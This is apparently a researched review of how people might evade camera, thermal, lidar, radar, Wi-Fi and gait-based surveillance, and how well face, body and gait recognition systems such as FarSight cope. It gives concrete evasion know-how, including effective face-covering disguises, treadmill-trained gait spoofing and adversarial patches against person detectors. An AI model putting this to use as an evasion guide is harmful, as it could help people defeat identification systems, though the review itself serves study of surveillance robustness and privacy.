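Much of this success seems to come from carrying something bulky. In simulation, random combinations of object and pose succeeded 71% of the time on average, compared with 88% for computed ones. A lidar alarm that responds to any moving object of roughly human size would probably still go off. An ordinary camera beside the lidar might also detect the person, but the researchers left that test for future work.

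Some attacks on self-driving cars work against several sensors at once. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes 3D-printed objects that evaded systems combining a camera and lidar, and a 2024 study that used a single object against camera, lidar and radar together. These attacks involve objects on the road, not people hiding from surveillance. *You Can't See Me* (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates another method, which removes real obstacles from lidar data by firing a laser at the sensor. A pedestrian using it would need someone to aim the laser for as long as the pedestrian was in view.

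The closest equivalent for radar is a coating described in *Broadband Radar Invisibility with Time-Dependent Metasurfaces* (2021). Radar distinguishes moving objects from their surroundings by the change in frequency of their echoes. The coating cancels that change, so the radar filters the object out as background. The paper's example is an aeroplane. A walking person would be harder to hide, because the arms and legs move at different speeds from the body.

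Wi-Fi sensing detects people by the way their movements disturb radio signals. The published countermeasures mostly suit somebody who controls the building. In *Et Tu Alexa?* (2018), researchers detected movement inside a property by using a smartphone to listen to the Wi-Fi devices there. Making the access point obscure its own signal cut the detection rate to 47% and raised the false-positive rate to 50%, so an alarm was about as likely when nobody was there as when somebody was. *IRShield* (2021) uses reflecting surfaces placed in the room. The attacks listed in *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (2025) use interfering radio signals, shielding or altered data. A visitor could perhaps carry a transmitter, but that is much harder than wearing a shirt designed to fool a camera.

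### Who pays more?

Stick-on warming and cooling patches can fool a thermal detector for under $1 in materials, according to Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) in *HOTCOLD Block*. In edited images, six large patches succeeded 84% of the time in computed positions and 83% when placed at random without overlapping, so computing the positions hardly helped at that size. But the patches don't hide the wearer from a visible-light camera. Clothes that work against both kinds of camera are either conspicuous, like the metal-and-print outfit, or need a battery and advance warning, like the heated T-shirt. Adding bulky objects to defeat lidar would make the wearer even easier for a guard to notice.

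The seeker has to buy a sensor for every place it wants to protect, while the hider can wear one outfit everywhere. None of these studies estimates the cost of a complete multi-sensor system. Thermal cameras generally cost much more than ordinary ones of similar resolution, and cheap ones produce coarse images. The thermal camera that Wei and colleagues used has a resolution of 160 × 120 pixels, so a person who fills a tenth of the picture's height is only 12 pixels tall. That resolution may be enough at a doorway but not across a car park.

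A seeker doesn't need extra sensors everywhere, though. A few thermal cameras at entrances would force a hider who doesn't know where the cameras are to mask their body heat all the time. Each new type of sensor requires another pattern or material that has to work on the same body without spoiling the others, and under the either-alarm rule the whole outfit fails if any part of it does. The seeker can also treat disagreement between sensors as a warning, as Zhou, Wu and colleagues suggest for cars. If a thermal camera shows a warm, walking figure that the visible-light detector can't find, that is a good reason to send someone to look. Dogs and warm engines would set off the same check, so it makes most sense at a quiet site at night, where a guard has time to respond.

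## How well can systems recognise people by face, body and gait together?

A person who hides only their face from a long-range camera will often avoid an automatic alert, but may still end up on a short list of candidates. FarSight, which combines face, body shape and gait, was tested with about 880 people on file. It missed 45% of people when their faces were visible and 69% when they weren't, with false alerts in 1% of searches for people not on file. When the face was unusable, it still ranked the right person among its top 20 candidates 91% of the time.

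### Faces, near and far

Face recognition is now very accurate when the camera is close and the face is uncovered. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) compared the best algorithms of 2015 and 2024 on footage of people going about their business. At a boarding gate, with 48,000 people on file and a threshold that allowed one false positive, the miss rate fell from 9% to 0%, rounded to the nearest percentage point. On a concourse, with the same number on file and ten false positives allowed, it fell from 35% to 5%. News footage of celebrities, who often appear in profile, was harder. The best 2024 algorithm missed 20% of them, even with only 935 people on file and 100 false positives allowed.

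Distance helps the hider more. Hom and colleagues also tested algorithms on videos of cooperative people shot through long lenses, with 48,000 people on file and a 1% false-alarm rate. The algorithms could still recognise faces at 300 m, even when warm air distorted the picture, but did much worse at 650 m and beyond.

IARPA's BRIAR programme (Biometric Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range) funds research on this problem. It is a four-year effort to help counter terrorism and protect critical infrastructure, according to AFCEA's *BRIAR Program Tackles Thorny Biometrics Challenges*. FarSight is one of the systems developed under the programme, and researchers test such systems on the programme's outdoor videos of volunteers.

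A distant video may contain only a few good views of a face, so it matters how the software chooses between frames. Tu, Narayan and colleagues (2026), in *TransFIRA+*, score each frame by how clearly it points to the right person:

$$m = s(z,\mu_{\text{own}})-\max_{j\neq \text{own}} s(z,\mu_j)$$

Here $z$ is the template from the frame, $\mu_{\text{own}}$ is the average template for the person in it, $\mu_j$ is the average for another person, and $s$ is the cosine similarity. If a frame scores 0.45 against the right person and 0.30 against the closest other person, $m$ is 0.15 and the frame is useful. If the scores are 0.20 and 0.35, $m$ is −0.15 and the frame matches the wrong person better. In use, the system doesn't know who the person is, so a second network learns to predict $m$ from the frame alone. The system discards frames with a predicted $m$ of zero or less and gives the best of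 the others more weight.

Tu and colleagues tested the new method on BRIAR footage, using a recogniser trained on ordinary web photographs. It had to confirm whether two sets of images showed the same person, with a false-match rate of one in a million. The recogniser confirmed 8.5% of true matches when it averaged all frames equally and 59.8% with the new method. The other scores for this test are multiples of 1/260 but 59.8% isn't, so the filter may have removed some hard cases from the count. A recogniser trained on BRIAR footage confirmed 75% with simple averaging.

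This makes looking down or turning away most of the time less effective, because a few careless seconds may be enough to identify someone. But if no frame passes the filter, the system makes no face template. Keeping the face covered throughout could prevent any frame from passing, and the system would then need another trait, such as body shape or gait.

### Turning a body and a walk into numbers

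Once software has turned body shape and gait into templates, it can use them much as it uses a face template. FarSight's face template has 512 numbers that describe the face and one that rates the picture's quality. The body-shape template has 2,048 numbers and the gait template 8,192. One person's three templates take up about 0.041 megabytes, so templates for a million people would fit into 41 gigabytes, less than the storage of many phones.

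Older gait systems reduce each frame to a silhouette or a stick figure. FarSight instead starts with a large, general-purpose image model, which describes each small square of the picture in numbers. One part of the gait software then removes the background, a second picks out the shape of the body, and a third smooths away fine texture to leave something like a skeleton. Another network combines the results from the whole walk into one template. The smoothing might reduce the effect of a printed pattern, but Liu and colleagues didn't test that.

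To recognise body shape, the designers trained a network to match pictures with 16 pairs of opposite descriptions, such as muscular and slender, or long and short torso. They also used computer-generated 3D bodies so that the network would learn body shape rather than clothing. This doesn't fully work, because loose clothes and unusual poses still change how a body looks. Gait also varies with clothing and walking speed.

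### Combining the scores

The system compares each template with the stored ones and gets three scores for every person on file. It then has to combine them, although one may be missing or misleading. A simplified version of FarSight's approach is

$$S = w\,s_{\text{face}}+(1-w)\,s_{\text{rest}},$$

where $w$ is an estimate, from 0 to 1, of how good the view of the face is, and $s_{\text{rest}}$ is the combined score for gait and body shape. Suppose someone on file walks past in a scarf and scores 0.1 for the face and 0.8 for the rest. With equal weights, the total is 0.45, and a threshold of 0.6 would reject the match. If the software recognises that the face is nearly useless and sets $w$ to 0.1, the total is 0.73 and the match goes through.

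In an earlier BRIAR test, weighting by quality lowered FarSight's miss rate from 49.1% to 42.9% when faces were visible. When faces weren't visible, the share of true matches that the system confirmed, at a false-match rate of 0.1%, rose only from 56.1% to 56.6%.

Using several traits can be less accurate than using one if the rule for combining their scores is poor. *Identity-Conditioned Score Fusion for Open-Set Person Re-Identification* (Yao, Nazarovs and colleagues, 2026) compared a range of rules on the same recordings. In one collection, the best face model alone missed 13% of people. Combining it with three other models and taking whichever score was highest raised the miss rate to 51%.

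Their own method gives each person on file different weights, because one person may have an unusual walk and another an unusual face. For each trait, it measures how well the stored samples separate that person from everyone else:

$$d'=\frac{\mu_{\text{same}}-\mu_{\text{other}}}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\sigma_{\text{same}}^2+\sigma_{\text{other}}^2\right)}}$$

The two $\mu$ are the average similarity between samples of the same person and between that person and others, and the two $\sigma$ are the standard deviations. Suppose a woman's gait samples have an average similarity of 0.7 to each other and 0.3 to other people's, while for her face the averages are 0.6 and 0.5. If all the standard deviations are 0.1, $d'$ is 4 for gait and 1 for the face. With only these two traits, the method would give gait about 75% of the weight and the face 25%. Covering her face would then help her less than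 it would help someone with an ordinary walk.

Some newer systems handle the traits together. In *SapiensID*, Kim, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained a single model that works on both face and whole-body pictures, whichever parts are visible.

### FarSight's results at long range

Liu and colleagues tested FarSight on 1,619 recordings of 424 people, taken from far away or from above. They searched two files of about 880 people each. A miss here means the system failed to identify someone on file, with the threshold set so that 1% of searches for people not on file produced a false alert.

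| Trait | Missed, face visible | Missed, no usable face | In top 20, face visible | In top 20, no usable face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 57.1% | 82.5% | 80.0% | 42.9% |
| Gait | 75.9% | 78.3% | 93.2% | 90.6% |
| Body shape | 83.1% | 86.6% | 82.9% | 79.1% |
| All three | 44.9% | 69.3% | 95.5% | 91.0% |

Gait is the most useful trait for drawing up a short list, but it can rarely identify someone on its own. The right person usually scores high, but so do some strangers, and a threshold strict enough to exclude the strangers also rejects most correct matches.

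The columns without a usable face are the closest thing here to a test of face covering. However, they include faces that were too small or blurred as well as hidden ones, and the recordings differ from those with visible faces, so the rise from 45% to 69% is only a rough guide to what a mask would achieve. The volunteers also weren't trying to hide their build or walk.

FarSight would be hard to use for live alerts in a crowd with these error rates. If 10,000 people walked past, and ten of them were on file but had covered their faces, the system would raise about three correct alerts and 100 false ones. London's police got ten false alerts from more than 3 million faces. FarSight would need a much stricter threshold to come near that rate, which would make it miss even more people.

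A detective with a recording of a burglary has an easier task. If the burglar is one of the 880 people on file, a list of 20 names will probably include the burglar's, and the detective can check alibis and phone records. The list would help less with a million people on file, because many more of them would resemble the burglar.

Using several cameras also makes identification more likely. If a person with a hidden face passes five cameras and the misses are independent, the chance that all five fail to identify them is $0.693^5$, or 16%. The real chance is probably higher, because a walk that is unremarkable at one camera will be unremarkable at the next. A stranger who passes all five would have up to a 5% chance of causing a false alert.

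FarSight has improved quickly. The previous version, presented in 2024, missed 91% of people when it had no usable face, and its gait recognition was close to useless for confirming a match. NIST has independently tested the newer system's face recognition. It missed 32%, compared with 53% and 66% for two commercial products, at the same 1% false-alert rate and with an average of 559 people on file, each with one frontal photograph. The evaluation did not cover body or gait recognition, or attempts at evasion.

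### Does it help to change clothes?

Early systems for following people between cameras relied heavily on clothing, so a new coat could defeat them. Yao and colleagues tested systems on three collections in which people change clothes. The next table gives the share of people missed by the best single model of each type and by the best combination of models, at a 1% false-alert rate.

| Collection | People on file | Face only | Body or gait only | Combined |
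|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCVID (video) | about 120 | 13% | 53% | 9% |
| MEVID (video) | about 43 | 99% | 50% | 48% |
| LTCC (still images) | about 60 | 99.8% | 42% | 29% |

When the face is clear, as it evidently is in most of CCVID, changing clothes does little to help someone avoid recognition. In the other two collections, the face model is nearly useless, so the system has to rely on the body. It then fails to recognise between a quarter and a half of people, even though there are only a few dozen to choose from.

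These figures are imprecise, especially the last one. In each LTCC trial, about 15 people served as the strangers and supplied roughly 100 searches, so a 1% false-alert rate means a single false alert. The combined miss rate of 29% has a standard deviation of 21 points between trials. Collections this small can show that one method beats another, but not how a system would perform in a city.

Liu and colleagues retrained FarSight on a smaller public collection in which people wore different outfits in the stored and new recordings. With 109 people to find and another 111 on file, the combined system missed 39.6% at the same false-alert rate, while face recognition alone missed 58.7%. Changing clothes is therefore a weak defence by itself, but it helps someone whose face the camera can't use.

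### Covering the face

The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) covers attacks on face recognition that use hats, printed masks, stickers and projected light. Other researchers have used spectacle frames and make-up. Many of these designs are computed patterns, like those on adversarial clothing. Petrelli and colleagues point out that such patterns take considerable expertise to make, and that researchers have mostly tested them in good light with the person and the camera in fixed positions.

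An ordinary covering removes information instead of exploiting a particular model's mistakes, so the hider needn't know which model the camera uses. But it has to cover enough to prevent a match. In 2020, NIST digitally added face masks to photographs and compared them with unmasked pictures of the same people. The best algorithms failed to match about 5% of the masked photographs, up from 0.3% without masks, and many others failed on 20% to 50%. Those algorithms dated from before the pandemic, when developers had little reason to train on masked faces.

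Petrelli and colleagues asked designers how they would avoid being recognised. The designers came up with 120 ideas and tried 50 in the laboratory. The 19 that worked led to seven disguises for further testing, including goggles, three printed snoods (tubes of fabric worn around the neck and face) and hats with built-in lights.

In the main trial, 39 people wore each disguise in turn and walked towards a camera at a mock entrance gate. The software had one good photograph of each of them on file, and it chose the name that came up most often in the video. The researchers ran the 2023 recordings through newer models in 2024, then added about 3,000 strangers' faces to the file. These are the shares of white participants, the largest group with 22 people, whom the software identified correctly:

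| Disguise | Best 2023 set-up, 39 on file | Best 2024 set-up, 39 on file | One 2024 model, 39 on file | Same model, about 3,000 on file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Snood with crosses | 48% | 95% | 95% | 68% |
| Snood with blobs | 33% | 90% | 71% | 30% |
| Snood with lines | 18% | 76% | 62% | 20% |
| Goggles | 40% | 68% | 50% | 24% |
| Hat with lit brim | 55% | 45% | 32% | 24% |

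The first two columns overstate how well a camera operator would do, because the researchers picked the best set-up for each disguise after seeing the results, while an operator has to choose one in advance. Still, newer models clearly made up for much of what the snoods and goggles hid.

Disguises regained most of their advantage when the file was larger. Identification of people without a disguise barely changed, but identification of those wearing the snood with lines fell from 62% to 20%. The likely reason is that the few features still visible are enough to tell someone apart from 38 other people but not from 3,000. Among the nine brown participants, identification in goggles fell from 67% to 11%, and among the eight black participants it fell from 38% to 12%. In groups this small, one person can change the result by several percentage points, but identification in goggles fell in all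 three groups.

The snoods and goggles were the four most effective disguises in 2023, ahead of the more elaborate lights. This supports the case for ordinary coverings, but the trial had no plain snood, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the fabric and how much from the print. The print seems to matter, since with the larger file the same model identified 68% of people wearing the cross print but only 20% of those wearing the line print. The trial also didn't include a computed pattern, so it shows that a disguise can work without computation, but not whether a computed one would work better.

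The setting of the larger trial also favoured the software. In a smaller trial with 14 people, the researchers put cameras high in the corner of a hall and above a corridor door, and the software did much worse. In the hall, the better of the two models identified more than 70% of people only when they wore no disguise or wore the light-up hat with its lights off.

Some faces were much harder to identify than others, with or without a disguise. Disguises also increased the number of times people were mistaken for one man on file. This happened 55 times when the white participants walked past undisguised, and an average of about 95 times in each of the ten disguise conditions. Petrelli and colleagues suggest that he has a common face. If he were on a police watchlist, other people's disguises could lead to him being stopped.

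### What a covered face leaves behind

Someone in goggles and a snood still reveals their body shape and gait. To hide from a combined system, they would have to cover their face, disguise their outline with loose clothes and perhaps change how they walk for as long as they are in view. A partial disguise could still help, because each weaker score lowers the total, but the system can give more weight to whichever trait remains clear.

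None of the studies described here tested a combined face, body and gait system against people physically trying to defeat it. Petrelli and colleagues tested disguises against face recognition alone, and the volunteers in the FarSight recordings had no reason to hide. A useful experiment would film the same people with and without face coverings, loose clothes and a deliberately altered walk, in every combination. It would report both how often the system raised an alert and how often the right name appeared on the short list, because a disguise could prevent an alert without keeping the name off the list.

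Adversarial clothing may make hiding harder, because if the pattern fails even once, the system can record a conspicuous shirt. FarSight's tracker could use that record automatically, since it reconnects people's paths by comparing their appearance with stored patches. After its wearer walks behind a bus, a shirt with a rare, brightly coloured print should be easier to pick out again than a grey coat, which resembles many others. Liu and colleagues didn't test such shirts, and a computed pattern might confuse this comparison too, but a hider can't rely on that.

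If a hider's face is uncovered in one recording, the system can also save the body shape and gait from that recording under the person's name, then use them to search for the person on another day, in different clothes and with the face covered. Yao and colleagues found that adding each confident match to a person's stored samples improved later recognition, as long as the threshold for adding them wasn't too high.

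## Can a person disguise or imitate a way of walking?

People seem to find it easy to disguise their own walk but hard to imitate someone else's. When 100 people in a 2007 experiment copied a partner's walk, they were no more likely to pass for that partner, but they changed their own walk enough to avoid recognition. That system used a motion sensor on the belt, and most later imitation studies also relied on worn or carried sensors. There appears to be no published test from 2025 or 2026 in which people changed how they walked to deceive a camera running a current gait model.

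*Gait disguise* means changing one's walk to avoid being recognized, and *gait spoofing* means changing it to be mistaken for a particular other person.

### What a gait system measures

Most camera-based gait models use software that separates the walker from the background in every frame and keeps only a small black-and-white silhouette. *Cross-Covariate Gait Recognition* (Zou, Fan and colleagues, 2023) used silhouettes of 64 × 44 pixels. A neural network then turns the sequence of silhouettes into a template. The silhouette contains no colour, so a printed pattern can matter only if it stops the person detector from finding the wearer or distorts the silhouette. *RobustGait* (2025) tested six leading models and found that their robustness depends partly on the program that extracts the silhouettes, so distorted silhouettes are a real weakness. Coats and bags also change the silhouette.

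Skeleton-based models estimate where a person's joints are and track their movement. This removes much of the effect of clothing, but also a lot of information about the body. On SUSTech1K, a set of recordings of 1,050 people, a skeleton model from 2022 ranked the right person first in only 19% of searches. *MHRGait* (Duan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) raised this to 68% with a 3D body model that describes the pose of the body and hands in 184 numbers per frame. The best model in the paper's comparison that used body outlines reached 87%.

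Wearable systems use motion sensors like those in a phone. A common first step is to combine the acceleration in three directions into one value,

$$m=\sqrt{x^2+y^2+z^2},$$

which stays the same however the phone is turned. Some systems then cut the signal into gait cycles of two steps each, average them, and compare the result with the owner's stored cycle. The person has to carry the device, so this method suits unlocking a phone better than surveillance.

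A snood can cover a face for hours without effort, but walking involves the whole body. In *Understanding Person Identification Through Gait*, Hanisch, Muschter and colleagues (2022) concluded that gait data are hard to anonymise because they are highly redundant and their parts depend on each other. Duan and colleagues' results illustrate the redundancy. On a dataset in which people changed clothes or carried bags, their model ranked the right person first 68% of the time, compared with 56% without the hands and 40% with the hands alone. Someone who changes only their stride therefore leaves many other cues that the system can use.

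### Walking like somebody else

The largest imitation test is in Gafurov (2008), *Performance and Security Analysis of Gait-based User Authentication*. With the threshold set so that both error rates were equal, the system wrongly accepted 13% of strangers and rejected 13% of genuine users. Participants worked in pairs and copied their partner's walk, first while walking behind them and then alone, but this didn't help them pass.

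Choosing the right target did help impostors. At a 13% false-acceptance rate, a person's ordinary walk would pass for about 13 of the other 99 people, on average. Gafurov found that impostors who knew whose walk was most like their own were a serious threat. Knowing the users' genders also helped, because strangers of the same gender passed more often.

Stang (2007), in *Gait analysis*, gave 13 people more feedback by showing them a live graph of their movements and a score after each five-second attempt. Some exceeded a 50% match, and Stang concluded that people could learn to imitate a walk. But all the target recordings came from one person, and Mjaaland (2009), in *Gait Mimicking*, argued that the pass marks were arbitrary and that some participants could reach them just by timing their footsteps correctly.

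Mjaaland then trained seven imitators with video, scores and personal coaching. Six practised for about five hours each, and the seventh for about 60 hours over six weeks. Six of the seven reached a plateau and fell back whenever they tried to pass it. *Treadmill Assisted Gait Spoofing (TAGS)* (Kumar, Isik and Phoha, 2020) reports that the imitators found it hardest to focus on several features of the target's walk at once, and said that too much practice made their own walk mechanical. Some looked almost exactly like the target on film, but their sensor readings were still far from the target's.

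In *Smartphone-Based Gait Recognition* (2017), Muaaz and Mayrhofer recruited people trained in mimicking body language, but none of them succeeded in imitating another person's walk. Kumar and colleagues got a very different result by putting the imitator on a treadmill.

| Study | People on file | Imitators | Practice | Strangers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gafurov | 100 | Participants in pairs | Two rounds | 13%, no increase |
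| Mjaaland | 50 | 7 | 5 hours; 60 for one person | 6.2%, no increase |
| Muaaz and Mayrhofer | 35 | 4 or 5 (accounts differ) | Ten minutes beside the target, then live feedback | 13%, no increase |
| Kumar and colleagues | 18 | 1 | Treadmill training until the readings matched | 4%, rising to 26% |

Kumar and colleagues trained their imitator to match readings from the target's phone rather than copy the target's appearance. A real attacker would have to steal those readings, perhaps through a malicious app. A program compared them with the imitator's own readings and showed the imitator whether to change speed, step length, step width or thigh lift. Training continued until more than 70% of the imitator's values for each of five measurements fell within the target's range.

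The method that had done best in ordinary tests became the easiest to fool, with its false-acceptance rate rising from 2% to 41%, so accuracy against strangers who walk normally is a poor guide to security. Keeping the choice of measurements secret helped the defender. In an earlier test on the same recordings, the system used the measurements that the imitator had trained on, and 38% of imitations passed. When it chose different measurements for each user, the rate for the same type of sensor fell to 23%.

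A single imitator can show that spoofing is possible, but not how many people could do it. The scenario is also very different from street surveillance. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a thief could take away a smart car or a locker and unlock it with the help of a treadmill, but someone walking past a camera can't use one.

### The right clothes and the right build

The main camera-based spoofing test, reported by Hadid, Ghahramani and colleagues in *Improving Gait Biometrics under Spoofing Attacks* (2013), examined how much the right clothes and build would help an impostor. They filmed 22 people in a laboratory tunnel, in their own clothes and in identical white overalls, then compared each person in overalls with all the others. Nobody was imitating another person's walk.

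The system had an equal error rate of 4% for a separate group of 113 people in ordinary clothes, meaning that it accepted 4% of impostors and rejected 4% of genuine users. The rate was 28% for people in matching overalls. At a threshold that rejected 10% of genuine users, the system accepted 60% of impostors in matching overalls, and 80% if each impostor also chose the target with the most similar build. The system evidently relied heavily on clothes and build rather than movement.

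Hadid and colleagues reduced these figures to 15% and 20% by dividing the body into ten horizontal strips, analysing each one separately, and using a simpler method of comparison. These changes made the system perform slightly worse when nobody was attacking it.

The stored recordings also showed people in overalls, so the test resembles a hospital or laboratory where people wear uniforms more than it resembles a street. The system is also old and used hand-designed descriptions of texture rather than a deep neural network. Duan and colleagues' newest model, which combines outlines with 3D pose, ranked the right person first 92.7% of the time in a condition labelled "uniform", compared with 93.3% in normal conditions. This suggests that impostors in matching clothes might succeed less often against it, but finding the best match on file is a different task from rejecting an impostor, and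 nobody appears to have repeated the 2013 test on such a model.

### Walking unlike oneself

Disguise is easier than spoofing because any walk sufficiently different from the stored one is enough. Gafurov compared the imitators' altered walks with their normal ones and concluded that it is easy to change one's gait enough to avoid recognition. The imitators were trying to copy a partner, not to hide, so a deliberate disguise might work even better. However, this evidence also comes from a belt sensor rather than a camera.

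Much more research covers changes that people make for ordinary reasons. In camera tests described by Gafurov, Sarkar and colleagues (2005) identified 78% of people when they changed shoes between recordings, 61% when they carried a briefcase in only one recording, and 32% when they walked on grass in one and concrete in the other. Gafurov found that heavy footwear made people harder to tell apart by their ankle motion. But a backpack of about 4 kg hardly affected identification with a sensor in the trouser pocket (86.3% without the backpack and 86.2% with it). Earlier work cited by Hadid and colleagues found that a trench coat or flip-flops could significantly reduce recognition by camera.

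Injury is the largest gap in the research. Gafurov noted in 2008 that nobody had studied how injury, illness, drunkenness or pregnancy affected gait recognition. Zou and colleagues compare 21 collections of gait recordings, including their own, and none lists injury as a condition. So there is little basis for saying how well a real or faked limp would work as a disguise.

Recent models have recovered much of what ordinary changes used to cost the seeker. These are the shares of searches on SUSTech1K in which three models ranked the right person first, as reported by Duan and colleagues:

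| Condition | GaitSet (2019) | DeepGaitV2 (2023) | MHRGait++ (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69% | 87% | 93% |
| Bag | 68% | 84% | 92% |
| Umbrella | 63% | 86% | 92% |
| Changed clothing | 37% | 53% | 72% |
| Night | 23% | 29% | 57% |

MHRGait++ adds the 184 pose numbers to DeepGaitV2's outlines. The outline part of the system produces 16 descriptions of the walker and the pose part produces only two, so a plain average would give pose 11% of the weight. Duan and colleagues give each part half. Suppose a thick coat puts a man's outline at a distance of 0.9 from his stored outline, while his pose is only 0.3 from his stored pose. The plain average would be 0.83, but equal weights lower it to 0.60, so the system is more likely to match him correctly.

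Several changes at once are still a serious problem for gait recognition. Zou and colleagues filmed 970 people in 53 conditions, including walking at nearly a trot, carrying 8 to 15 kg, wearing a thick coat, climbing stairs, and combinations of these. Speed, umbrellas, crowds and mixed conditions all reduced accuracy significantly. When the stored and new recordings could come from any condition, the best model based on body outlines ranked the right person first only 42.5% of the time. A version that also labelled the parts of the body reached 52.7%.

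Progress on this problem has been slow. On a smaller version of the collection, DeepGaitV2 scored 39.4% and MHRGait++ scored 41.6%. Someone who changes their coat, what they carry and how fast they walk all at once may therefore still be much harder to identify, although these volunteers weren't trying to hide.

Surroundings unfamiliar to the system also help the person hiding. When Duan and colleagues trained MHRGait++ on a different dataset, its overall score on SUSTech1K fell from 91% to 67%. Even the higher figure overstates the system's ability, because everyone in these searches was on file, so the model was never tested on recognizing that a passer-by was a stranger.

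### Editing the video instead of the walk

Many attacks on gait models change the silhouettes after the camera has recorded the person. *Temporal Sparse Adversarial Attack on Sequence-based Gait Recognition* (2020) describes an attack that alters only a few frames in a sequence. The survey *Deep Gait Recognition* (2021) reports that GaitSet, then a leading model, was vulnerable to this attack. In *An Experimental Consideration on Gait Spoofing* (2023), Hirose, Nakamura and colleagues tried to generate a target's whole silhouette sequence from a single photograph.

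An attacker can use these methods only with access to the video or to the silhouettes sent to the recogniser, because a pedestrian can't choose the individual pixels of their own outline. Someone who breaks into the computer system to get that access could instead delete the frames or substitute footage of an empty corridor. The seeker's best protection against these methods is to secure the network and the recordings, which does nothing against someone who changes how they walk.

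The owner of the footage can use the same techniques to protect people's privacy. One method in the survey *Privacy-Protecting Techniques for Behavioral Biometric Data* (2021) cut identification from 90% to 40%, while software's recognition of what people were doing fell only from 96% to 87%. Another cut gait recognition from about 100% to between 4% and 29%, depending on the model.

*GaitProtector* (2026) tests this kind of editing against current outline models, including one that the researchers did not use to design the edits. It also considers a simple countermeasure, in which a seeker forces every pixel to black or white. This can remove the changes that some methods hide in grey pixels, which make up about 2.8% of the pixels in two collections of silhouettes.

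### Keeping it up

Gait recognition needs a sequence rather than a single good frame, but the sequence can be short. The recordings by Zou and colleagues average 110 frames at 25 frames a second, or 4.4 seconds. That is roughly three gait cycles of about 1.4 seconds each.

A five-minute walk through a station contains 68 stretches of that length. If a hider had a 95% chance of keeping up an altered walk in each one, and lapses were independent, the chance of avoiding any lapse would be $0.95^{68}$, or about 3%. Lapses probably cluster when the person is tired or distracted, which would improve those odds. One lapse might not trigger an alert, because gait alone rarely clears a threshold like FarSight's, but a few seconds of natural walking could put the hider on a detective's short list.

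The seeker also needs to see the whole body for those few seconds, which may be difficult in a crowd or from an overhead camera. The seeker must have an earlier recording of the person's normal walk for comparison. If the hider had always used the altered walk when a camera could link it to their name, the recordings on file would show that walk, and the hider would do better to walk normally when hiding.

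Carrying a heavy bag or wearing a thick coat changes a person's silhouette and takes no concentration, but developers already train and test their models on such changes. A deliberately strange walk is less likely to resemble the training data, but it takes constant attention, and a guard may notice it before the software flags it.

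## Do larger models and more computing power favour the hider or the seeker?

Scale alone doesn't seem to protect the seeker. In tests from October 2026, patches computed for YOLO26s, one of the newest detectors, stopped it from correctly locating 65% of the people it would otherwise have found. Some large detectors resist patterns made for other models better than small detectors do, but patterns made using larger models also tend to work on more detectors. Extra computing power helps both sides, and a useful amount seems to cost a hider less than it costs a seeker.

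"Scale" can mean more parameters (a model's internal numbers), more training data, a newer design, or more computing power used for an attack or a defence. These usually change together, so when a newer detector does better, any of them could be the reason.

### Generations of detectors

For the APDE benchmark, Zheng and colleagues computed patches separately for each detector and measured its average precision (AP) with no defence in place. AP rose with every YOLO version they tested, from 22 for YOLOv2 to 65 for YOLOv7, which could suggest steady progress. The table shows these scores beside two columns of results from the TriPatch tests by Yan and colleagues, where a detector's AP without a patch is set to 100.

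| Detector | Year | APDE, mixed patches | 2019 cardboard-patch method | TriPatch (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 2017 | 22 | 6 | 1 |
| YOLOv3 | 2018 | 28 | 14 | 12 |
| YOLOv4 | 2020 | 40 | 20 | 19 |
| YOLOv5 | 2020 | 46 | 13 | 6 |
| YOLOv7 | 2022 | 65 | – | – |
| YOLOv8 | 2023 | – | 16 | 7 |
| YOLOv9 | 2024 | – | 16 | 7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 2015 | 46 | 39 | 28 |
| Deformable DETR | 2021 | 5 | – | – |

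The APDE scores are only suggestive. The YOLO versions differ in design and training as well as size, and newer versions usually find more people in ordinary pictures, so they start from a higher score. Many of the attacks were also developed on older models and may work better on them. And the detectors can't all have been tested against the same attacks, because 13 methods and 11 detectors would require 143 types of patch and the benchmark has 94. The mix of attacks matters a great deal, since the 2019 method left AP at 34 on average and a method that makes natural-looking patches left it at 73.

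When each detector's starting score is set to 100, scores under attack stop rising at YOLOv4. YOLOv8 and YOLOv9 did worse against TriPatch than YOLOv3, and Faster R-CNN, the oldest detector in the table, did best. *AdvReal* found a similarly flat trend from YOLOv8 to YOLOv12.

*The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) gives scores with and without patches for four recent versions of YOLO. The patches were weak because they had been computed for image classifiers, not detectors. YOLOv8, v9, v10 and v11 each lost 8% to 9% of their original score, as did Faster R-CNN. When the researchers added image noise as well, the losses ranged from 33% for YOLOv9 to 57% for YOLOv8. Resistance did not improve steadily from one version to the next in either test.

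### Large and small versions of one detector

Comparing versions of the same detector comes closer to isolating the effect of size. In *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), researchers at Fraunhofer IOSB, a German institute, used YOLOv10b to compute camouflage patterns and put them on the clothes of computer-generated people. Compared with unoptimised camouflage in the same colours, the patterns lowered AP by 18 points for the large YOLOv9e and 50 points for the small YOLOv9s.

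This supports the view that larger models favour the seeker, but the tiny YOLOv12n lost only 27 points. The smallest models started about 20 points lower, so they had fewer points to lose. A small drop can therefore mean that a detector is robust or that it wasn't very good in the first place.

An earlier and broader study found that size helps both sides. *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection* (Bayer, Münch and colleagues, 2024) tested 280 patches on 28 detectors. Large enough versions of YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 resisted patches from other families better than most detectors did. But patches computed on a larger version also usually transferred better than those computed on a smaller one. A seeker who uses a large public model may therefore get some protection from it, but a hider can download the same model and compute a better pattern on it. Both studies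 edited images digitally and did not test printed patterns.

### Does a newer design help?

Most YOLO models are convolutional, which means they build up an answer by combining information from neighbouring areas of the picture. Deformable DETR is a *transformer*, so it uses *attention*, a calculation of how much each part of the picture should draw on other parts, including distant ones.

Deformable DETR's AP of 5 in APDE came from patches computed on Deformable DETR itself. Patterns made for other designs work less well against it. In *AdvSerial* (2026), patches computed on YOLO models fooled it 16% to 62% of the time, while patches computed on Deformable DETR fooled YOLO models about 74% of the time. But the YOLO patches did even worse against Faster R-CNN (4% to 30%), which is older and convolutional. These detectors probably resisted the patches because they were unlike the model the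 attacker had used, not because they were new.

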